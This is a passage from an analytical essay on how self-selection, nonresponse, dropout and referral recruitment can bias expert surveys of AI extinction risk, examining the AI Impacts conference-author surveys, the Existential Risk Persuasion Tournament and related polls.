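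The weak effect on participation may not carry over to experts on catastrophe, such as a busy virologist who gets an unexpected email about human extinction. Everyone in this experiment had signed up to receive surveys and had just completed one. Most panel members who received the first invitation had ignored it (the response rates were 4.1% and 14.8%). The effect on the answers is at least as relevant. If the invitation comes from an institute known for its concern about AI, some respondents may raise their estimates a little to be helpful, and better sampling would not correct this.

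A researcher can also say less about the survey's subject. Gummer and colleagues cite an experiment by McGregor and others in which not mentioning a survey's political content raised the response rate. Inviting people to a survey on "the future of AI" would probably attract a broader group than inviting them to one on extinction, though respondents might then be surprised by the extinction question and skip it.

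### What a response rate is worth

Readers tend to judge a survey by its response rate, and the formula partly supports this, since a given covariance produces less bias when the average response probability is higher. In the table, the response rates for worried researchers and the others are 30% and 10% in one case, and 60% and 40% in another. The gap is 20 percentage points in both cases, but the bias falls from 4.3 points in the first to 1.4 in the second.

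Response rates alone are a poor guide to self-selection bias. Halving both groups' response rates, from 30% and 10% to 15% and 5%, leaves the mean at 9.1%, because the covariance between response probability and forecast halves along with the average response probability. If a reminder brings in only worried researchers, the overall response rate rises from 14% to 17%, but the mean moves further from the true mean forecast.

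Studies of real surveys support this. Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, compiled 59 studies designed to measure the bias and found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and their measures of bias, according to the US National Research Council's review *Nonresponse Bias* (2013). The review also describes a comparison by the Pew Research Center, which ran one survey in its usual five days and again with far more time and effort. The response rate was 25% in the first version and 50% in the second, yet 77 of 84 results were statistically indistinguishable. The other seven differed by 4 to 8 percentage points.

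That is reassuring about general opinion polls, but less so about surveys whose subject is related to people's reasons for answering. The review gives the example of volunteering. People who volunteer are also more likely to answer surveys, so as response rates fell over the years, surveys probably contained a growing share of volunteers. The usual remedy, weighting by age or sex, can't correct this, because volunteers are also more likely to answer within each age group and each sex. Weighting did work for a survey on adult education in which women had responded more often than men, because sex accounted for the problem and the researchers knew everyone's sex. When a survey asks for estimates of extinction risk, opinion about extinction is the factor most likely to affect who responds, and researchers don't know the opinions of people who don't respond.

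Pursuing reluctant people can also produce less careful answers. In 1963, Cannell and Fowler found that people who needed more reminders before taking part in a health survey were more likely to under-report their hospital stays, which they interpreted as a sign of less effort. Similarly, an expert who responds only after a fourth email may enter 1% just to finish the survey.

### 303 invitations and 76 answers

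Researchers can at least compare the people who answered with the people on their list. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) did so in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, which surveyed experts on reducing large-scale harms from AI. They compiled a list of 303 experts from influential publications, recommendations and their own professional networks, and 76 responded. The experts on the list specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

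AI safety experts made up 35.6% of the list and 38.2% of the respondents, or 29 people where a proportional response would have given 27. Uuk and colleagues suggest that the strong response from safety experts might mean those most concerned about AI are over-represented, but they say they have no confidence in this or any of their other explanations because the sample is so small. They are right to be cautious, since even if everyone on the list had been equally likely to answer, chance would typically have moved the number of safety experts by three or four either way.

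Even if the difference is real, it could hardly change an average. The survey did not ask for the probability of extinction, but suppose it had, and that every safety expert on the list would have said 20% and everyone else 1%. The change in the mix would have raised the mean from 7.8% to 8.3%.

But the small difference doesn't rule out self-selection either, because the comparison is between specialties, and opinions can differ a great deal within one. Suppose half of the 108 safety experts on the list were very worried, and that 22 of them responded, along with 7 of the others. The respondents would still include 29 safety experts, and the comparison would look just as reassuring. The comparison also provides no information about people whom the researchers' networks missed.

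Other differences in the survey were larger. People in industry made up 17.2% of the list but only 7.9% of the respondents, which is 6 people instead of about 13 and harder to attribute to chance. Uuk and colleagues think that academics and people at non-profits may be more concerned about AI than people in industry, so the shortage of industry respondents could have pushed the answers towards greater caution. They also say the respondents as a group may lack practical knowledge of which measures would work. Experts living in Britain responded at nearly twice the rate of those in the United States, about 36% against 19%, which a theory based on concern would not have predicted.

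Some surveys of AI researchers, including those by the research group AI Impacts and by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, have also looked into the people who did not answer.

### When the worried stay silent

Self-selection can bias the mean in either direction, depending on which experts are more likely to respond. Critics of surveys on AI risk usually assume that alarmed experts reply more often than busy or dismissive ones, which would raise the mean. But if only 5% of the 200 worried researchers in the example respond, compared with 10% of the others, the mean falls to 3.1%, and the published figure understates the concern among researchers on the list.

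Illness gives people a reason to care about a health survey, but it can also keep them from taking part. Belgium's national health interview survey had a response rate of 61.4%, and its estimate of how many people were in poor health was 19% lower than the estimate from the census, which had a response rate of 96.5%. In an American survey that included an eye examination to detect diabetes, people who missed the examination were 59% more likely to report fair or poor health than respondents to the main survey. The National Research Council gives both cases as examples of bias.

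Alarm about extinction could have a similar effect. Someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years may think her time is better spent preventing it than filling in a questionnaire. She may also regard numerical estimates as false precision, or be bound by a confidentiality agreement that makes any answer feel risky. Concern for their reputation can also keep people quiet, as it did with the infectious-disease experts who would not let David Manheim quote them. Sceptics who are irritated by talk of doom, however, may be keen to answer so that they can register a 0%.

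Seniority may also affect the result. Senior people made up 33.1% of the list that Uuk and colleagues compiled but 25.0% of the respondents, while the share of junior people rose from 11.9% to 18.4%. If Samuel Marks is right that people close to the technology grow more concerned as they become more senior, losing senior people would lower the average concern, while losing industry staff might raise it. Both effects can occur in the same survey and may partly cancel out, but nobody can know by how much without the opinions of the people who didn't respond.

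### Skipping the question

People who accept an invitation to a survey can still skip questions. The National Research Council treats this separately from refusing the whole survey, because a survey with a high overall response rate can have a low one on a particular question.

Some surveys invite respondents to skip questions. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked which of 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security deserved more money. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 (about 10%) took part. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise, rated the areas within them for importance and for how much progress $10 million could buy, and skipped any they didn't know well enough. The top-ranked area, on how new abilities emerge as models grow, had an average importance score of 5 out of 5, based on three ratings.

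Having respondents mostly rate their own subjects makes sense, since a cryptographer's opinion on the psychology of chatbots has little value. But it repeats, on a smaller scale, the self-selection that occurs when people choose a field. The core of the invitation list was people who had written key publications in each area, and people seldom publish on problems they consider unimportant. O'Brien and colleagues treat their ranking as only directional because the sample was small and coverage was uneven. They are more confident in the finding that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable, which they call a strong signal for funders. That signal is weaker because most of the ratings came from people judging their own subjects.

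Respondents also select themselves when they choose whether to answer a question about extinction. Someone who has thought about the subject for years can readily give a number. Someone who considers it unknowable or silly may skip the question, and so may a careful specialist who knows only one part of the scenario. In the first version of the example, 60 worried researchers and 80 others responded. If all the worried researchers answer the extinction question but half of the others skip it, there are 60 answers of 20% and 40 of 1%. The mean rises from 9.1% to 12.4%, and the median from 1% to 20%.

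The median flips because the two effects multiply. The worried researchers were three times as likely to accept the invitation and, once they had accepted, twice as likely to answer the question. That made them six times as likely to give an answer, more than the four times needed to flip the median. Neither difference would have been enough by itself. The bias formula still works if p is the probability of getting through every stage.

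### Staying to the end

Interest helps people finish a survey as well as start it. *Dropouts on the Web*, from the *Journal of Official Statistics*, describes respondents as repeatedly deciding whether to continue. At first, they are still influenced by whatever persuaded them to take part, such as a payment, a promise that the survey would be short, or an interest in the topic. As the survey goes on, fatigue and boredom become stronger relative to these motives. On this account, a long questionnaire should lose the less interested people first, unless they have another reason to continue.

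The same seems to hold for surveys that question the same people repeatedly over months or years. Gummer and colleagues cite Frankel and Hillygus's finding that politically interested members of political science panels were less likely to drop out than members with little interest in politics. A forecasting tournament that runs for months, as the XPT did, requires even more patience.

If 80% of the 60 worried researchers who answered the question finish the questionnaire, and 60% of the 40 others do, 48 worried researchers and 24 others are left. Assuming the study discards incomplete questionnaires, it has 72 answers from a list of 1,000. Their mean is 13.7%, almost three times the true figure.

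Dropout is easier to investigate than the earlier stages. The National Research Council points out that researchers running a panel survey already have the first-round answers of everyone who later leaves. They can check whether the people who left had given lower estimates than those who stayed, and adjust if so. They can't do this for people who declined the first invitation or never entered the field.

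## What do surveys of AI conference authors measure?

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, used the author lists of large AI conferences as the sampling frame for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction comes from these surveys.

### From 21,800 names to 2,637 answers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes each step in building the sampling frame for the 2023 survey. The researchers started with everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They then searched the papers and other sources for email addresses and wrote to every address they found.

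| Stage | People left | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at the six venues in 2022 | About 21,800 | Everyone who published elsewhere, in other years or not at all |
| Authors with an email address | 20,066 | Those whose address the team could not find |
| Authors with a working address | 18,459 | 1,607 whose invitations bounced or failed |
| People who opened the survey | 3,270 | Those who ignored or declined the invitation |
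| People who answered at least one question | 2,778 | 492 who looked and left |
| People who answered a direct question about extinction | 2,637 | Those who gave up earlier or skipped it |

Most of the coverage error arises in the first row, where nobody can measure it. The list leaves out people who never publish, roboticists who present only at robotics conferences, and anyone who published in 2021 and 2023 but not in 2022. The missing and dead addresses probably belong mostly to people who have moved, such as students who lost their university accounts when they graduated.

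The list also needs cleaning, because one person can appear on it many times. People who opened the 2023 survey had published at an average of 1.3 of the six venues, so a researcher who joined the six lists without removing duplicates would invite many of them twice. However, merging entries by name may combine two different people called Wei Zhang.

Surveys of conference authors count every co-author equally, whether they run the laboratory or joined it last year. A conference list consists largely of people near the start of their careers, so the term "AI experts" may suggest more seniority than they have. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for only five years.

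In return, the researchers get a population that anyone can check, unlike the 92 names that Schuett and colleagues picked by judgment. The response rate also has a clear meaning. The 2,778 respondents were 15% of the people with working addresses, or just under 13% of all the people named. The researchers can also look up the people who didn't answer.

### Four surveys

The first survey went to authors from the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 people contacted responded, or 21%. Respondents were asked to consider a future in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave probabilities for five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median probability for the extremely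 bad outcome was 5%.

In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the authors from the same two conferences, because another survey was using the other half of the addresses. It received 738 responses, a response rate of 17%, which implies about 4,300 invitations. The team also began asking directly about extinction, with two versions of the question, and added a third in 2023. Each respondent saw only one version, chosen at random. The means and medians below are from the preprint on the 2023 survey (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which has the same title as the journal article.

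| What respondents gave a probability for | 2022: answers, mean, median | 2023: answers, mean, median |
|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, once machines surpass people at every task | 559; 14%; 5% | 2,704; 9%; 5% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 149; 15.7%; 5% | 1,321; 16.2%; 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same | 162; 20.5%; 10% | 661; 19.4%; 10% |
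| Future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | Not asked | 655; 14.4%; 5% |

From the 2023 survey alone, a journalist could truthfully report 5%, 9%, 10%, 16% or 19%. A minority of very high answers raised the means. On the first question, one respondent in ten put the chance at 25% or more.

Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause extinction, so the third row can't be more probable than the second, yet its median is twice as high. Respondents were assigned to the versions at random, so the wording is the likely cause. Perhaps naming a route to disaster makes the disaster easier to picture. The first question produced a lower mean than the direct ones, possibly because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

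None of the questions is about extinction alone. "Disempowerment" could cover a world in which everyone survives but machines make the decisions. Grace thinks literal extinction may be only a small part of what respondents had in mind, since some mentioned other outcomes in their comments.

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The respondents had again published at top AI venues. AI Impacts describes the survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. The smaller number doesn't show that authors have become less willing to answer, because the response rate also depends on how many people AI Impacts invited. The figures in the table record what authors said before most of the recent progress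 in AI.

### An invitation that doesn't mention extinction

Invited researchers would have found it hard to avoid particular questions by declining, because they were told little about the surveys' content. The 2016 invitation did not mention it, and the 2023 one gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The surveys were also short, at 12 minutes in 2016 and a median of about 16 in 2023.

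Respondents also received money. In 2023 the team first offered $50, or a charity donation of the same amount, to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. It also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. These steps should help attract people with no particular interest in the future of AI, just as the $2 payment attracted people with no interest in birds.

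The disguise was imperfect, because the 2023 emails included the names of some of the researchers, their affiliations and links to earlier surveys. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods (2025), Grace says that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, because they often know about the survey. A few wrote to check that colleagues who shared their interest in safety had been invited. But in 2022 she sent invitations under various logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its alarm about AI. The logo made no noticeable difference to the response rate, although she says this was not a careful experiment.

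### Comparing the silent with the rest

After the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues used public sources such as academic websites to compare 406 respondents with a random sample of 399 nonrespondents. The two groups differed little in citations, seniority, gender or country of origin. The 406 exceeds the 352 respondents they count elsewhere, perhaps because it includes people who started the survey but did not finish it.

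The 2023 check compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents and found larger differences. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as people on the list overall, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Grace and colleagues conclude that most groups responded at similar rates, which understates these differences.

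The differences may still have had little effect on the result. The median answer to the direct extinction questions was 5% in both industry and academia. Among authors with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. The share was only 48% among respondents with 20 or more years in their field. This doesn't fit Samuel Marks's impression that concern grows with seniority, though he was talking about people close to the technology at AI companies.

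But if employer and citations hardly predict people's views on extinction, matching the sample on these traits does little to ensure that it matches on opinion. The comparison rules out large errors caused by the traits it covers, but worried people within each group may still have answered more often, as they may have within the specialties that Uuk and colleagues compared.

Even a modest difference of this kind could change the median. Suppose that authors who put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more were 1.4 times as likely to respond as the others, with response rates of 17.6% and 12.6%. They would make up 57.8% of the respondents, as they did in 2023, but just under half of the list, so the median for the whole list would be below 5%.

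There is some evidence that the median can vary this much. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 of 2,652 took part. According to Grace and colleagues, the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. The frame and the 20% response rate were both almost the same as AI Impacts'. The lower median could be due to who answered, the rest of the questionnaire or the year, although AI Impacts found a median of 5% both before and after 2019.

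In the 2023 survey, 38% of those who answered the question about long-run outcomes gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. That is about 1,000 published AI researchers, or more than 5% of those with working addresses, even if every non-respondent would have said zero. Grace says people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and these responses are enough to refute that.

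### Where people studied and how much they had thought

Region had a bigger effect than seniority. In 2016 respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task in 30 years, and those with degrees from North America in 74. By 2023 people who had studied in Asia expected this only 11 years sooner than everyone else. But their median answer to the direct extinction questions was 10%, while the North American and European medians were 5%. Since people from Asia were also less likely to respond, Grace argues that an unbiased sample would show more concern about AI.

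People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought "a little" or "very little". Grace and colleagues say this difference is hard to interpret because worry may have led people to think about the subject, just as it may lead people to choose careers in risk research.

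Two tables in the journal article also appear to contradict each other. In one, 71% of respondents who had thought more gave extremely bad outcomes a chance above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. In the other, the median for both groups is 5%. If 71% of a group answered above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%. Unless the two tables define the groups differently, one of them is wrong.

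### Too few answers, or the wrong people?

Critics of the surveys include the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the magazine *Scientific American*. In the FAQ, Grace answers the main objections she knows of.

One objection is that few people answered the questions about extinction. In 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,300 people, and 162 of them answered the version with the 10% median. The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction would therefore rest on about 80 people. Grace replies that respondents were assigned a version at random, so a small group can represent all of them. In 2023, 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions. Random assignment does make the 162 representative of the people who responded to the survey, but not of those who didn't.

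Another objection is that people who dislike the questions drop out. In Grace's worst case for 2023, the least concerned 5% left before the end, and the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%. Her calculation doesn't cover 2022, when 27% of respondents didn't finish. But the medians on both direct questions were the same in the two years and the means were nearly the same, which suggests that dropout didn't inflate them much.

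She also leaves out the 492 people who opened the 2023 survey and answered nothing. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction, so she expects little bias from leaving them out. She is probably right, although the median could change more easily than she implies. If all 492 had left because they considered the risk negligible, counting them would lower the share who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance from 57.8% to about 49%, and the median would fall below 5%.

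Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the 2023 survey, and some critics suspect that AI Impacts wants to please its funders. Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on payments that reduce bias while introducing bias elsewhere. This reasonably answers an accusation of deliberate distortion, but unconscious influence, for instance on the choice of questions, is harder to exclude.

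People who aren't used to small probabilities may also write 5% when they mean something like 0.0001%. The organisers of the XPT found that college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question came with examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace doubts that this explains her results. Someone who means a tiny fraction of a percent and wants a whole number would more likely write 0 or 1 than 5.

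Her best reply addresses the suspicion that alarmed people were more likely to respond. She looked only at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning that the subject had at most come up in conversation a few times. They are unlikely to have taken the survey because they feared extinction, and their median was still 5%, so alarmed people alone don't explain that figure. However, this group also includes only people who responded. Authors who find any talk of AI's future silly may have thought just as little about it and deleted the email.

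### Experts on something else

Respondents who have thought less about extinction are less likely to be campaigners, but they also have a weaker claim to be experts on it. In the 2023 survey, only 10.3% said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Another large group said they had thought "a lot", which the questionnaire explained as enough to have their own views.

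Conference authors specialize in at most the first two steps of the four-step scenario described earlier. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack both forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors.

Conference authors also give inconsistent forecasts about their own field. The 2023 respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave a date of 2116. The two events are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap of about 70 years. Answers also depended on whether respondents had to supply years or probabilities. The 50% point was 17 years away in one format and 34 in the other. If wording can change forecasts of AI progress this much, the same people's forecasts of extinction deserve at least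 as much caution.

Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University had a broader complaint about the 2023 survey, telling reporters that such polls "don't have a good track record", according to BreezyScroll. Torres cited a 2012 study in which experts' long-term predictions about AI were no more accurate than the public's. Grace, who doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable, argues that governments have to act on somebody's guess about AI, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. That is a reason to consult AI researchers, though not to consult only them.

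### Other lists of authors

Surveys that start from different lists of researchers reach different parts of the field. A 2022 survey of authors at computational linguistics conferences had 327 respondents from a target population of 6,323, about 5%. Of the respondents, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey did not ask for a probability, so these answers, like other verbal forecasts, can't be converted into a median probability.

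In 2025 Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London published a survey with around 4,250 respondents, about 50% more than AI Impacts had in 2023. AI Impacts puts the response rate at 4%, which implies that the team invited roughly 100,000 people. Grace criticises the team for not making clear how it chose whom to invite, for excluding about 20% of completed questionnaires and for apparently not reporting any attempt to measure nonresponse bias. She runs a competing survey, so her assessment is not neutral. A list that long may well include kinds of researchers who don't publish in the six elite venues her survey sampled from. If so, the UCL survey has less coverage error than hers but more room for nonresponse bias.

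The Pew Research Center also used conference lists for its 2025 survey of AI experts, but included only people living in the United States. Its results can't represent AI researchers worldwide, and the regional differences in AI Impacts' data suggest that researchers elsewhere would probably answer differently.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews published a poll of 103 researchers. Even if it had drawn them at random and all of them had answered, a reported share of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

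## Does recruiting through advocacy networks raise the estimates?

Researchers who want to survey specialists in human extinction have no list like the one AI Impacts used, so they usually start with people they know and ask them to pass the invitation on. Many people who study extinction belong to, or have friends in, effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Part of that movement campaigns about extinction. The people invited may therefore include a higher proportion of campaigners than a complete list would, and campaigners may give higher estimates than other specialists.

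### From one wave of referrals to the next

People tend to suggest colleagues they know and like. The request can add to this, because researchers typically ask for the names of thoughtful people, and most of us think people are more thoughtful when they agree with us.

Suppose members of a movement refer other members 80% of the time, and outsiders refer other outsiders 90% of the time (the numbers are invented). A researcher who belongs to the movement starts with members only, and everyone refers one person. The first wave is 80% members. The second wave is 66% members, with 64% referred by members (80% of 80%) and 2% referred by outsiders (10% of 20%). The third wave is 56% members.

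In general, if the share of members in one wave is m, the share in the next is 0.8m + 0.1(1 − m). The share is stable at one third, and each wave closes 30% of the remaining distance to it. In the table, members put the chance of some catastrophe at 10%, and outsiders put it at 1%.

| Wave | Share of members, if the first people are all members | Mean estimate | Share of members, if the first people are all outsiders | Mean estimate |
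|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 10% | 0% | 1% |
| First | 80% | 8.2% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Second | 66% | 6.9% | 17% | 2.5% |
| Third | 56% | 6.1% | 22% | 3.0% |
| Tenth | 35% | 4.2% | 32% | 3.9% |

Who starts a recruitment chain hardly affects the estimate by the tenth wave, but expert panels rarely recruit beyond two or three waves. In the third wave, a chain started by a researcher inside the movement still gives a mean estimate twice that of a chain started by an outsider. The medians differ even more, at 10% and 1%, because movement members are still a majority of that wave in the insider's chain and a minority in the outsider's.

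A long referral chain doesn't necessarily give the right estimate either. Suppose the field has 200 members and 800 outsiders, and each member knows 20 people in the field while each outsider knows 10. These figures fit the referral rates above, but because people with more acquaintances get more referrals, the chain still settles at one third members, although their true share is one fifth. The mean estimate settles at 4%, whereas a survey of the whole field would have given 2.8%. Members of a movement with its own forums and conferences may well know more people in the field than staff at government laboratories who can't discuss their work.

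### How the XPT found its experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) recruited experts partly by referral. Its organisers asked their professional networks to forward the invitation to experts. They also contacted organisations that work on extinction risk, university departments, and research laboratories at universities and companies, and advertised on blogs and Twitter.

One advertisement appeared on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. It was aimed at people who had studied these risks "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. Participants would earn between $2,000 and $10,000. The first reason listed for taking part was impact, with an endorsement from the philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. Experts who consider extinction far-fetched might have wanted the money, but the rest of the appeal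 was unlikely to attract them, and they probably didn't read the EA Forum.

About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently classified them by publications and work history, and a third person settled any disagreements after a discussion. The organisers chose 80 experts: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 generalists who study long-run risks to humanity. AI got the most places because it had the most questions. The screening could remove applicants who knew too little, but it couldn't add experts who had never heard of the tournament.

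The 89 superforecasters were recruited through Good Judgment Inc., a company that runs forecasting tournaments. They had either earned the title in earlier research or been among the top performers in the company's later tournaments.

About 42% of the experts said they had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent over 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

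Eight of the tournament's 14 biorisk experts were graduate students and one was a professor, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute. The tournament's main report counts only 12 biorisk experts. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most of the others, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, according to Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). But McCluskey met only a small fraction of the 169 participants, and the organisers say the tournament included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories.

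### Where the two groups differed

The XPT's forecasts for 2100 are below. In rows about a single hazard, "experts" means specialists in that hazard. Extinction means a world population below 5,000.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction through AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
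| Extinction through nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Extinction through engineered or natural pathogens | 1.01% | 0.012% | 84 |
| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | About the same | 1 |
| Over 10% of humans die within five years, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Over 10% of humans die within five years, through AI | 12% | 2% | 6 |

Ezra Karger, a research director at the institute, discusses the tournament in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism. He argues that if the experts were simply worse at handling tiny probabilities, their asteroid estimates should have been too high as well. The groups disagreed only on risks for which past data don't supply a rate.

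That pattern fits the suspicion that recruiting through advocacy networks raises the estimates, because people without data can more easily forecast what their friends believe. It also fits the opposite view, that specialists know things about AI and weapons that historical rates don't reflect.

The other rows give less support than one might expect to the suspicion that EA recruitment explains the gap. If it did, the gap should be narrower for nuclear war than for AI and engineered pandemics, the movement's best-known worries, but it is nearly the same for nuclear war as for AI. The nuclear experts may also have come through EA channels, in which case the comparison proves little. The gap for pathogens is much bigger, but the expert figure comes from seven people.

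AI Impacts' 2022 survey recruited conference authors without going through EA networks, and their median estimate was 5%. Its question was broader than the XPT's question about extinction by 2100 and had no deadline, so it should get higher answers. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that only EA recruitment could produce a figure as high as the XPT experts' 3%.

### An effect that nobody has measured

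The XPT organisers asked participants for their forecasts and about their EA involvement. Nobody seems to have published the forecasts split by involvement, so the size of the effect is unmeasured.

Suppose the 42% share also held among the AI experts. If everyone who had attended a meetup gave a higher estimate than everyone who hadn't, the remaining experts would supply the lowest 58% of the answers, and their median would be the panel's 29th percentile. If the two groups had identical opinions, leaving out the meetup attendees would not change the median. Neither extreme is likely, and the share among the AI experts could be well above or below 42%.

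Attendance at meetings is a crude measure of involvement in the movement. It counts a climate scientist who once came with a friend, and it misses a researcher who reads the movement's blogs every day and depends on its grants but doesn't go to meetings.

The institute expects that recruiting this way raised its estimates, at least for biological risks. A reader of Williams's post asked whether the recruitment might have favoured people more worried than the typical biorisk expert. The institute replied that several of its channels were close to EA or directly concerned with existential risk, and that its biorisk experts were probably more worried than people at the Global Health Security Conference. Williams then changed the post to say that the experts were unlikely to be representative, rather than that they "may not" be. The institute added that it didn't know what a proper sampling frame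 of biorisk experts would look like.

Karger calls the experts a convenience sample of people who were interested in a four-month project, and says he and his colleagues recruited them in a "somewhat ad hoc" way. He mentions the EA connection and the experts' relative youth. In the same interview, he says he would have liked to begin with, say, 2,000 people chosen by a definite rule, invite a sample of them, and explain which larger group they represented. He cites AI Impacts as a project that began with a well-defined list.

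The advertisement asked applicants for some of their views on existential risk before anyone was selected. If those answers included comparable forecasts, the institute could check whether the 80 successful applicants were more worried than the 400 or so it rejected. The comparison would not cover people who saw the advertisement and did not apply.

### Half the experts left

Once the tournament began, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with only 19% of the superforecasters. Superforecasters already spend their evenings on forecasting tournaments. Arguing online about catastrophic risk for four months is a much stranger commitment for a professor who runs a laboratory, and the professors who stay may be unusually convinced that the subject matters.

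Uneven dropout could make a panel less representative after recruitment has finished. About 34 of the 80 experts had attended a meetup and 46 had not. The published accounts don't report how many from each group stayed. If, hypothetically, 22 of the first group and 17 of the second had stayed, meetup-goers' share of the panel would have risen from 42% to 56%.

Karger thinks the dropout is a big problem for measuring how much debate changed people's minds, but a small one for the headline figures. He points out that the people who stayed hardly changed their forecasts, but this only shows that the final figures are close to what the same people said at the start. The first-round answers of those who left would show whether the dropout changed the headline figures. Karger believes the final forecasts represent what a full panel would have said, and he is better placed than most to know because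 he has the data.

Fourteen biorisk experts answered the survey before the tournament, but only seven answered it afterwards. The number of superforecasters who responded fell from 89 to 73. The biorisk experts' forecasts changed between the two surveys, but Williams found the same changes among those who had answered both, so dropout alone didn't cause them.

For its next study, on nuclear risk, the institute decided to survey about 100 experts instead of asking them to join a four-month debate. This should keep many more of the busy experts in the study.

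### Polls that began inside the circle

Some earlier polls sought only people who already worked on catastrophe. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled people who had come to Oxford for a conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. The estimate for natural and engineered pandemics together was about 2%, double the figure from the XPT's biorisk experts. Karger's search for earlier research turned up a conference survey of this kind, in which people had written down their forecasts very quickly.

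In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term risk from AI, and 44 answered. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been. The median answer was 20% for this happening because of too little technical safety research, and 30% for it happening because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. These figures can't be compared with the XPT's 3% for extinction, because a future can be drastically worse than it could have been without anybody dying.

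Bensinger's survey had a fairly clear frame for describing people who work on AI risk, but quoting it as the opinion of "AI experts" is misleading.

In a follow-up to the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited people because of their opinions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an adversarial collaboration in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 working out why they disagreed. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had given very low forecasts in the XPT. The worried participants were all domain experts, recruited through referrals from the wider EA community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk that also paid for this project.

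Karger says this was partly a response to critics who thought the XPT's experts had not represented the case for concern well. So the panel has drawn complaints both that it had too many people from the movement and that it lacked the movement's best advocates.

At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. (The definition covered extinction and a collapse from which civilisation would not recover for a million years.) Afterwards the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

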